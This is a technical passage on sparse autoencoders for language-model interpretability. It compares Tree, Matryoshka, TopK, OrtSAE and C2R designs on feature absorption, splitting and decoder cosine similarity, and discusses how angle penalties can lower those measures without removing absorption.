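In tests on GPT-2 small with 24,576 latents, Tree and Matryoshka SAEs had much less absorption and splitting than TopK SAEs, and much lower average maximum cosines. Matching Pursuit SAEs did worse than TopK on all three measures. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) explains that Matching Pursuit SAEs choose latents one at a time and subtract each contribution before choosing the next, which makes the latents used on one input roughly perpendicular, but not the whole dictionary. None of these designs penalises decoder angles, and in these tests the designs with lower cosines generally had less absorption and splitting.

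Cao and colleagues call the average maximum cosine "feature composition", following the Matryoshka work. The name is too strong, because duplicates, siblings and latents for neighbouring weekdays also raise the average. A composed latent for "blue square" raises it only if the dictionary also contains a similar latent, such as "blue" or "blue circle". Otherwise, the latent could combine two features and still be perpendicular to every other latent. The two measures of composition can also rank SAEs differently. In Llama 3 8B, the ReLU SAE had a much higher average maximum cosine than the BatchTopK SAE (0.52 against 0.33), but a meta-SAE explained less of its decoder variance (41 per cent against 46).

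A low average decoder similarity may also reflect dead latents, whose directions can stay close to random. Cao and colleagues list the large number of dead latents as a limitation of Tree SAEs.

Cao and colleagues' measurements suggest that a dictionary can keep both parent and child latents without high decoder similarity, even though a child's meaning includes its parent's. Among pairs where the parent fired every time the child did, the absolute decoder cosine was 0.044 in a Tree SAE and 0.060 in a TopK SAE, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. When both latents fire, the parent supplies the general direction, so the child needs to add only what is specific to it.

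These averages probably include many false families. One latent for times of day fired weakly whenever a latent for "Republican" and "Democrat" did, so the pair passed the firing test although the two are unrelated. Cao and colleagues therefore also require both decoders to align with the direction of a probe trained to detect the inputs on which the child fires. They can then identify a real family even when the parent and child decoders are perpendicular, which they couldn't do by comparing the decoders directly.

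Some similarity is still legitimate. In the earlier half-absorption example with equally strong features, the two latents have a cosine of 0.45, but both fire on exactly the right inputs, so the parent latent still works as a yes-or-no detector. Sibling latents can also be similar: neighbouring weekdays on a circle have a cosine of 0.62 even after a parent latent captures everything the seven days share. A penalty that forced such latents apart would make the dictionary a worse description of the model, and Jin and colleagues acknowledge that C2R may suppress distinct features whose directions are moderately aligned.

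### Training on the detector

OrtSAE's penalty is almost the same quantity as the average maximum cosine, but squared and computed in chunks. A low average maximum cosine therefore shows that the optimiser worked, and is no longer independent evidence about the latents. Adding C2R to OrtSAE gave an average of 0.066 in Gemma, below the roughly 0.09 that random directions would give. The directions are then more evenly spaced than random ones, so a further reduction can hardly mean fewer duplicates.

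SAEs trained in different ways can also have similar decoder cosines but very different absorption. At strength 1, C2R had an average maximum cosine of 0.168, slightly lower than the Matryoshka SAE's 0.187 at the same layer and L0, but its absorption was 0.135, nearly four times the Matryoshka SAE's. A cosine threshold calibrated on one kind of SAE could therefore miss absorption in another.

A small example shows how a penalty can separate directions without separating the information. Suppose two duplicate latents both write the feature direction $g$. Training could replace them with

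$$d_1=\frac{g+v}{\sqrt{2}},\qquad d_2=\frac{g-v}{\sqrt{2}}$$

where $v$ is any unit direction perpendicular to $g$. Their cosine falls from 1 to 0. If they fire together with equal strength, the $v$ parts cancel and the SAE still writes exactly $g$. The feature is now harder to find, since neither latent points along it and each has a cosine of only 0.71 with it. Spreading $g$ over $n$ perpendicular latents lowers that to $1/\sqrt{n}$. Sparsity works against this, because an L1 penalty rises by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$ and TopK uses up $n$ places, so it is more likely in an SAE with active latents to spare.

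Absorption has a similar problem, because the usual score depends on decoder directions. In the SAEBench version that *AbsTopK* (2025) describes, a general latent's failure to fire counts as absorption only if another latent supplies enough of the probe direction. Suppose an angle penalty removes the "starts with S" direction from the "short" latent, but the general "starts with S" latent still does not fire on the word "short". Measured absorption then falls because no latent supplies that direction, even though the general latent still misses the word. Overall reconstruction would barely change, since a word's first letter is a small part of its activation.

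Tests that remove latents and measure the effects suggest that much of the improvement is real. In spurious correlation removal, researchers train a classifier on biased data, such as data where profession correlates with gender, then switch off the latents for the unwanted property and measure how much the classifier recovers. On layer 12 of Gemma, BatchTopK scored 0.035, OrtSAE 0.086, C2R 0.105 and Matryoshka 0.117. This ranking matches the one for absorption but differs from the one for decoder cosine, which puts Matryoshka third.

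*Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) shows that an SAE can offset interference between similar decoder directions by changing the encoder's length, bias or alignment with the decoder. Latents with similar decoders can therefore fire correctly, and a penalty on decoders still leaves training free to adjust the encoder in these ways.

In *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Martin-Linares and Ling (2025) repeatedly retrained a Matryoshka SAE for Gemma 2 2B. Each time, they kept the encoder directions of the latents that mattered most to the model's predictions and reinitialized the entire decoder. After seven rounds they had a core of 197 latents, and new SAEs built around these latents' encoder directions had less absorption than ordinary Matryoshka SAEs. In the main version, the core latents don't have to compete with others to be active,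 which could by itself let general latents fire more often. A version with normal competition showed similar trends.

The firing-based absorption count from the previous section would help settle how much OrtSAE and C2R reduce absorption, because an angle penalty can't lower that count just by rotating the decoder. If the count stayed high while the usual score fell, the penalty would be hiding absorption from the score without reducing it.
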